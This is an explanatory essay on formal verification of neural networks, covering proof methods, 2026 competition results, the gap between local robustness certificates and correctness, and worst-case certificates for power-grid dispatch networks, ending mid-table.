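# From proved bounds on a neural network's output to evidence that it can be trusted in operation

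## What a proved output bound says and what it leaves open

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. An ordinary test checks the network's output for one input. A verifier is a program that takes a set of inputs, usually an infinite one, and proves that the output meets a stated condition for all of them, finds an input that breaks the condition, or stops without an answer. Engineers want such proofs for networks that steer vehicles, advise pilots, support medical diagnosis or dispatch power plants, because testing cannot cover every input these networks will receive.

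Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the effort to prove programs correct to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Turing's proof relied on the mathematical definition of the factorial. Because nobody has such a definition for a picture of a cat, Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove an image classifier correct in the same sense. Researchers instead prove narrower statements, for example that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left. How much trust such a proof justifies depends on how closely the proved statement matches what the user wanted.

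### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network computes a function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

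A network with two such units is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The network is meant to approximate x² for x between 0 and 2. We can think of x as a car's speed and x² as its stopping distance, in suitable units. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and f(x) = x. From 1 to 2, both units are active and f(x) = 3x − 2. The graph of f is two line segments that meet the parabola y = x² at x = 0, 1 and 2 and lie above it everywhere else in that range.

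*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. In the property "for every x in [0, 2], f(x) lies in [0, 4]", the set [0, 2] is the input domain and the limits 0 and 4 are the output bound. Most published work concerns local robustness, the property that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a given distance of one chosen input.

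A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property. Both terms describe how the verifier's answer relates to the property as written, so even a sound and complete verifier can prove a property that is of no use.

### Two networks with the same certificate

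The way to get an output bound with the least computation is to pass intervals through the network, layer by layer. If x lies in [0, 2], the first unit's output lies in [0, 2]. The second unit's input, x − 1, lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1], and doubling that gives [0, 2]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 4]. These steps are a complete proof of the bound, which happens to be exact here because f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 4.

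The network 4 − f(x) gets the same certificate by the same sound argument, because subtracting [0, 4] from 4 gives [0, 4] again. But it is useless as an estimate of x². It outputs 4 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 2, an error of 4 in both cases. A car using it would calculate a stopping distance of zero at full speed. The proved property restricts only the range of the output, and the two networks have the same range.

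Testing at 0, 1 and 2 would expose the bad network, which outputs 4, 3 and 0 where the right answers are 0, 1 and 4. The same tests show zero error for f, but f is wrong between the test points. On [0, 1] its error is x − x², which peaks at 0.25 when x = 0.5. On [1, 2] its error is 3x − 2 − x², which also peaks at 0.25, when x = 1.5. The worst-case error of f against x² is therefore 0.25.

The remedy is to put the ground truth into the property: for every x in [0, 2], |f(x) − x²| ≤ 0.25. This is a much better property to have proved, but it is also harder to prove.

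### Three ways to compute a bound

Plain intervals fail on the new property because they ignore that f(x) and x² depend on the same x. They put both in [0, 4], so they can only place the difference in [−4, 4]. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a similar case with two inputs between −1 and 1. The sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but intervals give [−4, 4]. The lost precision compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some inner layers to save memory, the final bounds moved by up to 5.64 in a network with four layers of 256 units and by up to 792 in one with six. All of these bounds were still sound, but a sound bound can be too wide to prove anything.

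The better form of **bound propagation** uses straight lines as bounds instead of numbers. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative l to a positive u, the output lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and on or above the line λz, for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with the region between two such lines is called a relaxation. It makes the problem easier to solve, and the resulting bounds are valid but may be loose. A method called CROWN combines these lines backward through the layers to the network's input x, so the output bounds are still functions of x.

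In the example, the first unit's input is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x exactly. For the second unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is x/2. Hence f(x) ≤ x + 2·(x/2) = 2x. The parabola x² lies on or above its tangent 2x − 1, so f(x) − x² ≤ 1. For the lower bound, x² ≤ 2x on this domain, and f(x) ≥ x + 2λ(x − 1). This gives f(x) − x² ≥ −2 with λ = 0 or λ = 1, and f(x) − x² ≥ −1 with λ = ½. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically by gradient ascent. The proved error bound falls from 4 to 1, which is still four times the true error.

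**Branch and bound** removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem where the relaxation is loose. The second unit is either off (x < 1) or on (x ≥ 1). If it is off, f(x) = x, and the tangent to the parabola at 0.5 is x − 0.25, so the difference is at most 0.25. If it is on, f(x) = 3x − 2, and the tangent at 1.5 is 3x − 2.25, so the difference is again at most 0.25. In both cases f lies on or above the parabola, so the difference is never negative. One split therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.25, which is the exact maximum.

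In a larger network, the verifier repeats this many times, in a loop that *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The verifier keeps a queue of subproblems and computes a quick bound for the next one. If the bound proves the property there, the subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, makes one copy of the subproblem with that unit on and one with it off, and adds both to the queue. When the queue is empty, the verifier has proved the property for the whole domain. K undecided units allow up to 2^K combinations, so the running time depends largely on how early the quick bounds close off branches.

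The third route, **mixed-integer encoding**, hands the whole problem to a general optimisation solver, with a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 for each undecided ReLU. Write z for ReLU(x − 1) in the example. Four constraints pin it down:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x − 1, z ≤ a, z ≤ x − a

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0 and x ≤ 1. Setting a = 1 forces z = x − 1 and x ≥ 1. This encoding uses no relaxation, so the solver finds the exact maximum of x + 2z − x², which is 0.25. However, exact solving can be slow. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, cite earlier work in which exact worst-case checks took up to five hours even for small power grids. They reformulated a simpler class of grid problems for a branch-and-bound verifier on a graphics processor, which could be more than 100 times faster than a commercial solver.

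Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best public evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a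 counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The totals hide large differences between kinds of network. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmark sets:

| Benchmark set | Kind of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
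| CIFAR-100 images | Residual convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | Residual convolutional | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet images | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | Attention, 2 or 3 layers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised convolutional | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days when they first appeared, and some runs never finished; three tools now settle all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each. The winning tool had no difficulty with VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but some of that network's properties let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet more than a third of their instances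 remained unsolved. Their proposers had filtered out the images that were easy to verify, so the success rate is not an estimate for typical images. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also gives a structural reason: transformers are harder to verify than classic networks because attention multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, and then applies a function called softmax. The two transformers also classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, and a proof that an answer is stable does not show that it is correct.

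Memory is another limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin's figures, the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier needs additional memory for its own lines and slopes.

Proved output bounds are mostly out of reach for language models. The competition's sentence-classification set uses a network of about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model, which the proof does not cover, turns each sentence into the list of 30 numbers that this network receives. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies models up to the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but each certificate covers only a bounded neighbourhood of a single input. Proving something about everything a current chatbot might write is a much harder problem.

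The competition also gives some idea of how far to trust the verifiers. Soundness is proved for an algorithm, but the program that implements it can have bugs. For most instances nobody knows the true verdict in advance, so a claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT received full marks because no counterexample turned up. On other sets the organisers penalised it ten times for a wrong verdict or a missing counterexample, so some doubt about the 200 proofs seems reasonable. Two benchmark sets address this problem. One consists of networks translated from logic puzzles with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples hidden where standard searches rarely find them. The winner received one penalty across the main track,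 on the set with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94, and Vibecheck received none.

### When the model of the world is wrong

Suppose the verifier is sound, free of bugs, and has proved that f stays within 0.25 of x². The road is now wet, and the true stopping distance is 1.1x². At top speed, x = 2, the car needs 4.4 units of road and f outputs 4. This is the worst-case error, 0.4, so the proved bound of 0.25 still holds for x² but not for the true stopping distance. The network never underestimates x², but it does underestimate the stopping distance on the wet road, and by the most at top speed.

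A short derivation shows what one can still guarantee. Write m(x) for the model that the proof uses and r(x) for the real process. Adding and subtracting m(x) gives

f(x) − r(x) = [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − r(x)]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, which is the triangle inequality. So for every x,

|f(x) − r(x)| ≤ |f(x) − m(x)| + |m(x) − r(x)|

Over the domain, the network's error in the world is at most its largest error against the model plus the model's own largest error. Here the model's error is 0.1x², which is at most 0.4, so the guaranteed bound is 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65.

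The true worst-case error is 0.4, so the rule is loose in this case. The network overestimates and the model underestimates, so their errors partly cancel, but this can't be relied on. If the real process were 0.9x², the model error would still be at most 0.4 and the guarantee 0.65, but the true worst-case error would be 0.5, at x = 5/3.

A verifier supplies only the first term. The second has to come from measurement or physics, because the verifier's input doesn't include the real process. If nobody can bound the second term, the proof gives no bound on the real-world error. Better training reduces only the first term. Even a network that computed x² perfectly would be wrong by 0.4 on the wet road. Cutting the network's error from 0.25 to 0.01 would take well over two units and would lower the guaranteed error bound only from 0.65 to 0.41.

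### What the certificate leaves open

A proved output bound leaves open whether the ground truth is right. Engineers can check stopping distances by measuring them, but the ground truth for an image classifier is usually a label that a person attached to a picture, and there is no formula to check that label against.

*Are the real inputs in the domain?* At x = 3 the network outputs 7 where x² is 9, an error of 2. The certificate does not cover this error because 3 lies outside [0, 2]. An input inside the domain can also be inaccurate. If the car is doing 2 and the speedometer reads 1.9, the network outputs 3.7, while the model's answer for the true speed is 4. This error of 0.3 exceeds the proved bound even though the proof is correct. With text, the domain is often a region of number lists around the encoding of a sentence, and many of those lists do not correspond to any sentence that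 a person could type.

A proved bound does not measure how often bad inputs occur. The error of f reaches 0.25 at exactly two speeds. If all speeds from 0 to 2 were equally common, the average error would be about 0.17, and it would be much lower for a car that mostly drove at speeds near 1. A counterexample refutes the property, but it may be an input that never occurs in operation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention quantitative verification, which computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy the postcondition. That proportion equals the frequency on the road only if all inputs occur equally often there.

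A proved bound on the network's output does not establish that the whole system is safe. Whether an error of 0.25 matters depends on the gap the car keeps, the brakes, and how the controller uses the network's output. The controller's action also changes the car's speed, which changes the network's next input.

The proof may not cover the program that runs. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. The proof also applies to only one set of weights, so it doesn't cover the network if an engineer retrains or compresses it before it goes into the car.

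## Labels as ground truth: when a changed answer is a mistake

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits, or "safe" and "unsafe". Its ground truth is usually a set of examples, each labelled with the right class according to a person or a simulation. Inputs between the examples have no labels to check the network against, so the usual property compares the network's answer at one input with its answers at nearby inputs.

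### Local robustness and certified accuracy

Write f(x) for the class that the network outputs at input x. By the standard definition, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) sets out, the network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a distance. Much verification work uses the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single input number. For an image, the set of allowed x′ contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Researchers call this set a ball, although under the L∞ distance it is shaped like a box. An x′ in the ball with a different answer is a counterexample. Counterexamples matter in practice because sensor noise alters inputs slightly, and a small change should not flip the answer.

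This definition doesn't use labels, so a network that outputs "safe" for every input is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Certified accuracy, which does use labels, is the share of labelled test inputs (x, y) for which a verifier has proved that f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x. It can't exceed ordinary test accuracy, because the proof also covers x itself.

Even so, each ball contains only one labelled point. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that nothing specifies the correct output anywhere except at the centre. Write O(x) for the true class of x. The conclusion that the network is right at x′ needs three equations:

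- f(x′) = f(x), which the verifier proves
- f(x) = O(x), which the label confirms
- O(x) = O(x′), which nobody checks

If the true class changes inside the ball, a locally robust network must be wrong somewhere in it.

### A certificate that covers unsafe states

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes the operating point of a machine. The machine is safe up to 0.60 and unsafe above that, but a network classifies it as safe up to 0.65. At 0.50, the label and the network's answer are both "safe". With a radius of 0.14 around that point, the verifier covers everything from 0.36 to 0.64, finds no change of answer and issues a certificate. The proof is correct, but the network wrongly classifies every point above 0.60 and up to 0.64 as safe.

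A perfect network changes its answer at exactly 0.60. For the same point and radius, the verifier reports a counterexample, such as 0.62, where the network's answer has correctly switched to "unsafe". The largest radius anyone can certify around 0.50 is just under 0.10 for the perfect network and just under 0.15 for the flawed one.

Certified accuracy across a test set can mislead in the same way. Both networks classify the five test points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correctly. At radius 0.14 the perfect network fails at 0.5 and 0.7, which are both 0.10 from its boundary, so its certified accuracy is 60%. The flawed network fails only at 0.7 and scores 80%.

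Any classifier that gives more than one answer will fail local robustness at some inputs, because however small the radius, some inputs lie within it of the boundary between answers. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticises assessments that test local robustness at randomly sampled inputs, because the result depends on whether the sample includes such inputs. We also can't tell from a failure near the boundary whether the boundary is in the right place.

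The certificate would prove the network correct throughout the ball if its radius were smaller than the distance from x to the nearest input of another true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write this distance as ε\*(x) in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In the example, ε\*(0.50) is 0.10, so a certificate of radius 0.09 would be enough. But knowing ε\* requires knowing where the true class changes. A better measure of distance does not remove this requirement, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance under which inputs of the same class are always closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could copy the label of the nearest known example and always be right.

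### Digits that change inside the ball

The same group showed in 2020 that this problem affects real certificates. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a grey value from 0 to 1. An existing network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. That radius is very large, since a radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any two digits into the same grey square.

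For each of 100 test images, a program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used that image to alter the test image by up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

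The certified network kept the original label on 96 of the program's 100 images, about what one would expect from its certificate. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones. The handmade images correspond to the points between 0.60 and 0.64. The researchers made them as damaging as possible, so the 12% does not estimate accuracy in use, but a certificate is supposed to hold for the worst inputs too.

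Robustness training seemed to make this kind of error more common. On the altered images that people now labeled differently, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Five networks built for robustness agreed 8% to 27% of the time, although for three of them the alterations went beyond what they were designed to resist. Training for a large certified radius rewards a network for ignoring changes that people consider meaningful.

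### A power grid, where a calculation can settle the answer

For some classifiers, a conventional program can compute the true class of any input. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) used this to check a network that classified the states of a power grid as safe or unsafe. Chevalier and colleagues describe this work as the first verification of power-system classifiers.

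The smaller test grid had nine buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. It had three generators, a wind farm producing 0 to 300 megawatts and one uncertain load of 0 to 200 megawatts. A state counted as safe if the grid would stay within its limits after the loss of any one of six transmission lines. The neural network's four inputs were the outputs of two generators, the load and the wind power. The third generator made up the difference between production and consumption.

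Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis spread 10,000 states evenly over the possible inputs, labelled them with the grid calculation, and kept 15% for testing. A network with three layers of 50 units classified 98.3% of the 1,500 test states correctly. It classified 11 unsafe states as safe and 15 safe states as unsafe. They also trained a sparse version with 80% of the weights set to zero, which classified 97.8% correctly. Verifying the sparse version around single states was about twenty times faster.

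Starting from one reference state, a solver uses the mixed-integer encoding to find the nearest input at which the network's answer changes. The network gives every closer state the same answer as the reference state, so these states form a certified region. The grid calculation then determines the true class of the input the solver found. If that class also differs from the reference state's, the network was right to change its answer. Otherwise, the changed answer is a mistake.

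This procedure can miss the error in the 0.60/0.65 example. Starting from 0.50, the nearest change of answer is just above 0.65, where the machine really is unsafe, so the check finds no mistake. The check does find the mistake when it starts from 0.70, because the network's answer changes to "safe" at 0.65, where the machine is still unsafe. Finding the error from the safe side requires comparing the size of the certified region with that of the truly safe region.

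Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis made this comparison for two reference states, and also computed the most wind power that the network would accept. All figures are percentages of each input's range:

| Quantity | Full network | Sparse network | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the "unsafe" region around maximum generation and load | 54.4 | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| Radius of the "safe" region around minimum generation and load | 29.3 | 32.7 | 31.7 |
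| Highest wind power in any state classified as safe | 90.3 | 89.0 | 92.5 |

The worrying error is in the sparse network's "safe" region, which is certified up to 32.7% although the grid has unsafe states from about 31.7%. The other errors are on the cautious side. Both networks reject some safe states near the edge of the "unsafe" region, and both accept less wind than the grid could take.

The 31.7% is less certain than the other ground-truth figures because it comes from a very large sample of states, not from an optimisation. A sample can miss the nearest unsafe state, so the true radius may be smaller. A smaller radius would make the sparse network's error larger. The full network's 29.3% is therefore only probably within the safe region.

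These figures also depend on restricting the solver to inputs for which the third generator can balance the grid within its own limits. Without that restriction, the highest accepted wind power was 97.4% and 99.1%, because the solver chose states that the grid can never be in, with full wind and nothing to consume the power.

A search around the 8,500 training states found 1,152 inputs that the sparse network misclassified. Retraining the network with these inputs added and correctly labelled raised its test accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test states with a newly found mistake nearby fell from 1.3% to 0.7% at a radius of 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% at a radius of 10%. But for radii above 1%, the share of test states with no change of answer nearby stayed about the same. Many of the remaining changes were correct because they crossed the true boundary. Certified accuracy at those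 radii would therefore not have shown most of the improvement.

An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) presents the method to grid operators and suggests that they can start to trust a network once they can anticipate its answer throughout a certified region. I would put more weight on the comparison with the grid calculation, which the article also describes, because the operator of the sparse network could anticipate the answer "safe" at a distance of 32% and still be wrong to act on it.

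The grid calculation was a simplified linear model of power flow, so even a neural network that matched it perfectly would still have that model's error. The approach was also hard to scale in 2019. On a grid with 162 buses, the solver had no result for the full neural network after 50 minutes, and only the sparse version was tractable. In *Verification of neural network based power system protection schemes*, Mederer, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks were still little used to protect real grids, and attributed this mainly to their opacity and vulnerability to manipulated inputs.

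### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

No grid calculation can check a network's answer for a handwritten digit, so someone has to look at a verifier's counterexamples to find out how many are real errors. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with counterexamples from the verifier α,β-CROWN in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*.

The definitions use an oracle O, standing for a domain expert, that assigns each picture a set of one or more acceptable labels. A counterexample x′ is a true positive if the network's answer f(x′) is not in O(x′), and a false positive if it is. For example, the verifier altered a 0 until the network classified it as a 6. The altered picture looks like both a 0 and a 6, so the counterexample is a false positive. Another altered picture is a true positive because it still looked only like a 1, but the network classified it as a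 3.

The most closely inspected results came from a network with two layers of 256 units, tested on 1,000 random MNIST images with a radius of 0.03. The verifier proved local robustness for 294 images, found counterexamples for 695 and timed out on 4. Nine other classifiers first served as a substitute for the expert, and a label counted as acceptable if at least three of them assigned it. By this standard, 48 of the 695 counterexamples were false positives.

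Afzal and colleagues then judged the pictures themselves. They decided that 13 of the 48 were real errors and that 44 of the other 647 were acceptable answers. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. (The paper prints 12.86%, which does not fit its counts.) The nine classifiers had recognised only 35 of the 79, so they were a poor substitute for a person. On a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same procedure gave 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7%. The researchers, not an independent panel, judged the pictures, so these rates depend on how they interpreted ambiguous images.

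They also tried a weaker property. The network's answer now had to stay within the set of labels that the nine classifiers gave to the original image, so a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 might receive either answer anywhere in the ball. The results for the same network were:

| Outcome | Standard property | Weaker property |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 294 | 307 |
| Counterexample, real error | 616 | 660 |
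| Counterexample, acceptable answer | 79 | 22 |
| Out of time | 4 | 4 |

False positives fell by 57, but only 13 more images gained a proof, while real errors rose by 44. In most of these balls, the verifier had stopped at an acceptable change of answer and found an unacceptable one when it had to keep searching. This weakens the study's conclusion that the standard property prevents verifiers from declaring trustworthy networks trustworthy, because the great majority of failed proofs for this network pointed to real errors.

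*From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, nevertheless advises developers to limit their reliance on local robustness. I think the advice is sound, but more because some certificates hold for the wrong reason, as with the 2020 digits. The 2025 study did not look for such certificates, since it examined the 695 counterexamples but not the 294 proofs.

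The thesis also considers ignoring counterexamples that the network classifies with low confidence, meaning a low score for its chosen class. In one case the network classified a photograph of a horse correctly with 86% confidence, and an altered version as a deer with only 24%. With a threshold of 80%, the verifier could prove that no image close to that photograph received a different answer with confidence above the threshold. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) develops a general language for such properties. These properties are useful if a person reviews every low-confidence answer. But confidence is another output of the network and can't replace the label. In a well-known example that the thesis reproduces, a network classified a panda correctly with 58% confidence and a barely altered copy as a gibbon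 with 99%.

In some uses, certain changes of answer are worse than others. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a study from the space sector, verified networks that detect anomalies in time series and grade their urgency. Confusing two urgency levels is less serious than classifying an anomaly as normal, so the study recomputed its results for anomalous series, counting only a change to "normal" as a failure. This requires deciding which mistakes matter but doesn't require new labels.

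### Inputs without an agreed label

All of this assumes that a competent person could identify the right answer, which is fair for ordinary test digits. In the 2020 experiment, everyone who labelled the unaltered images agreed on 98 out of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

Agreement was less common inside the balls. In one variant of the experiment, the program changed about 26 pixels on average and could change each by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues report that people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images, agreed on the original for 34, and reached no consensus on 18. These add up to 107, so the last figure should perhaps be 11. With either figure, more than a tenth of the images had no label that 70% of people agreed on.

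Whether the network is wrong on such an image depends on how we turn people's votes into ground truth. Suppose 60% of people read an image as a 4, 40% read it as a 9, and the network outputs 9. If the most common reading counts as the truth, the network is wrong. If every reading with at least 30% support is acceptable, which is roughly the rule Afzal and colleagues used for their nine classifiers, the network is right. If a label needs 70% support, the image has no label, and the network's answer is neither right nor wrong.

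Tramèr and colleagues' formal definition puts unreadable inputs in a separate "garbage" class and does not count them as failures of the network. That is reasonable for measuring errors, but a digit classifier with ten outputs still returns a digit for a smudge, and the certificate does not indicate that the input was unreadable. Accepting a set of labels for an ambiguous digit avoids forcing a choice between 4 and 9, but the proof then allows the network to switch between them on nearly identical pictures. This switching is harmful when reading a cheque, even if it may be harmless in a benchmark.

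## Putting the governing equations inside the proof

For a network that imitates a calculation, the ground truth is an equation or an optimisation problem that determines the correct output for every input. An engineer can encode this calculation alongside the network in the verification problem. A solver then searches the whole input domain for the worst-case error, the largest difference between the network's output and the correct one. This proof needs no labels. The 2019 study of grid classifiers instead used its grid calculation outside the proof, to label samples and to check inputs that the solver had already found.

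### Power flow and optimal power flow

Electricity grids are the best-developed example. Power spreads over all the lines according to their electrical properties and the voltages at the buses, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. A power flow calculation works out how it spreads. Engineers describe the alternating voltage at each bus with two numbers, a real and an imaginary part. The current in a line depends linearly on the voltages at its two ends, and power is voltage times current, so power is a quadratic function of the voltages, given by the AC power flow equations.

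DC power flow, a common simplification, treats the size of every voltage as constant and keeps only the angles, which describe how far the alternating voltages are out of step. The flow in a line is then proportional to the difference between the angles at its ends, so all the equations are linear.

Optimal power flow adds the decision of how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a generator or a line. Grid operators solve this problem repeatedly as demand, wind and sunshine change. A neural network trained on solved examples can answer much faster than a conventional solver. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* that a network for a 793-bus grid was about 60,000 times faster. But such a network may choose generator outputs that are too expensive or that the grid cannot carry.

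### Three certificates for one network

Suppose generator A costs €10 per megawatt-hour and generator B costs €30, and each can produce up to 100 megawatts (MW). Demand d lies between 60 and 150 MW. The cheapest dispatch uses A alone up to 100 MW and B for the rest. A network predicts B's output as

b(d) = ReLU(0.8·(d − 90))

and A supplies whatever is left, d − b(d).

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, define three kinds of worst case for such a network, and each gives a different number here:

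- The largest breach of operating limits is 2 MW. At a demand of 150 MW, the network assigns 48 MW to B, so A has to produce 102 MW.
- The largest distance from the correct solution is 8 MW. At a demand of 100 MW, A could do the job alone, but the network runs B at 8 MW.
- The largest excess cost is €160 per hour, at the same demand, because 8 MW come from a generator that costs €20 more.

Tests at 60, 80, 120 and 140 MW would find no breach at all and a largest distance of only 4 MW.

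A good result on one certificate can hide a bad one on another. At 150 MW the network's dispatch overloads A, and only for that reason is it €40 per hour cheaper than the correct one. Venzke and colleagues measured average excess costs slightly below zero on some grids, which is possible only when a dispatch breaks a limit.

### How the optimum enters the program

Breaches are the easiest of the three to certify. The solver needs only the mixed-integer encoding of the network, the linear DC equations and the list of limits. The other two certificates also need the correct dispatch for every possible demand, and the solver can't run a separate optimisation for each of infinitely many demands. Venzke and colleagues therefore replace the search for the cheapest dispatch with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that, for a linear problem, only a cheapest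 dispatch satisfies.

In the example, let A and B now stand for the correct outputs. Let λ be the price of one more megawatt-hour of demand, u the saving if A's limit were one megawatt higher, and v the amount by which B's cost exceeds the price. The conditions are:

A + B = d, A ≤ 100, B ≥ 0

λ = 10 + u, λ = 30 − v, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0

u·(100 − A) = 0, v·B = 0

The other generator limits never matter in this domain. If demand is below 100 MW, A has spare capacity, so u = 0. The price is then 10, v is 20, and B's output must be zero. If demand is above 100 MW, B has to run, so v = 0. The price is then 30, u is 20, and A must be at its limit. The conditions therefore reproduce the cheapest dispatch without a search.

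The last line contains products, which a linear program can't handle. But each product only requires one of two quantities to be zero, and a variable s that may be 0 or 1 can express that choice:

u ≤ M·s, 100 − A ≤ M·(1 − s)

Here M is a large constant. Setting s = 0 forces u = 0, and setting s = 1 forces A = 100. Replacing the products this way lets the network, the grid and the optimum fit into one mixed-integer linear program. If M is too small, the program excludes some correct dispatches, so Venzke and colleagues checked after solving that M had not restricted anything.

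*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the excess-cost certificate doesn't need the KKT conditions. The solver can compare the network's dispatch with any permitted dispatch, not just the cheapest. It maximises the network's cost minus the other dispatch's cost, and that difference is largest when the other dispatch is the cheapest one permitted. The argument also holds for problems that are not linear or convex. It fails for the distance certificate, because there the solver would pick the permitted dispatch farthest from the network's.

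On a 300-bus grid, with total demand varying by up to 5% and each load by a further 5%, the shorter program cut the average solving time from 4.9 hours to 2.9. On a 1,354-bus grid, neither version finished within six hours. For the widest range of demand on that grid, Chen and colleagues could show only that the worst-case excess cost, including penalties for overloaded lines, lies between $0.58 million, which one input reached, and $236 million, the upper bound they proved.

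### Proved and sampled worst cases

Venzke and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 units for seven test grids. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They solved the DC problem for 100,000 demand patterns per grid, trained on 80% of them, and recorded the largest error on the whole set. Then they proved the worst case over the continuous domain. The table gives the sampled figure, then the proved one, averaged over five networks per grid. Distance is a percentage of the generator's range, and excess cost is a percentage of the cost at full load.

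| Grid | Generator breach (MW) | Line breach (MW) | Distance (%) | Excess cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 / 2.8 | 1.8 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 3.3 / 3.8 |
| 39 buses | 51.9 / 270.6 | 37.2 / 120.0 | 6.2 / 64.4 | 0.6 / 3.1 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 / 23.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 18.6 | 0.2 / 1.8 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 / 997.8 | 15.6 / 510.8 | 35.0 / 265.7 | 0.2 / 1.6 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 / 3,658.5 | 692.7 / 3,449.3 | no result in 3 hours | no result in 3 hours |

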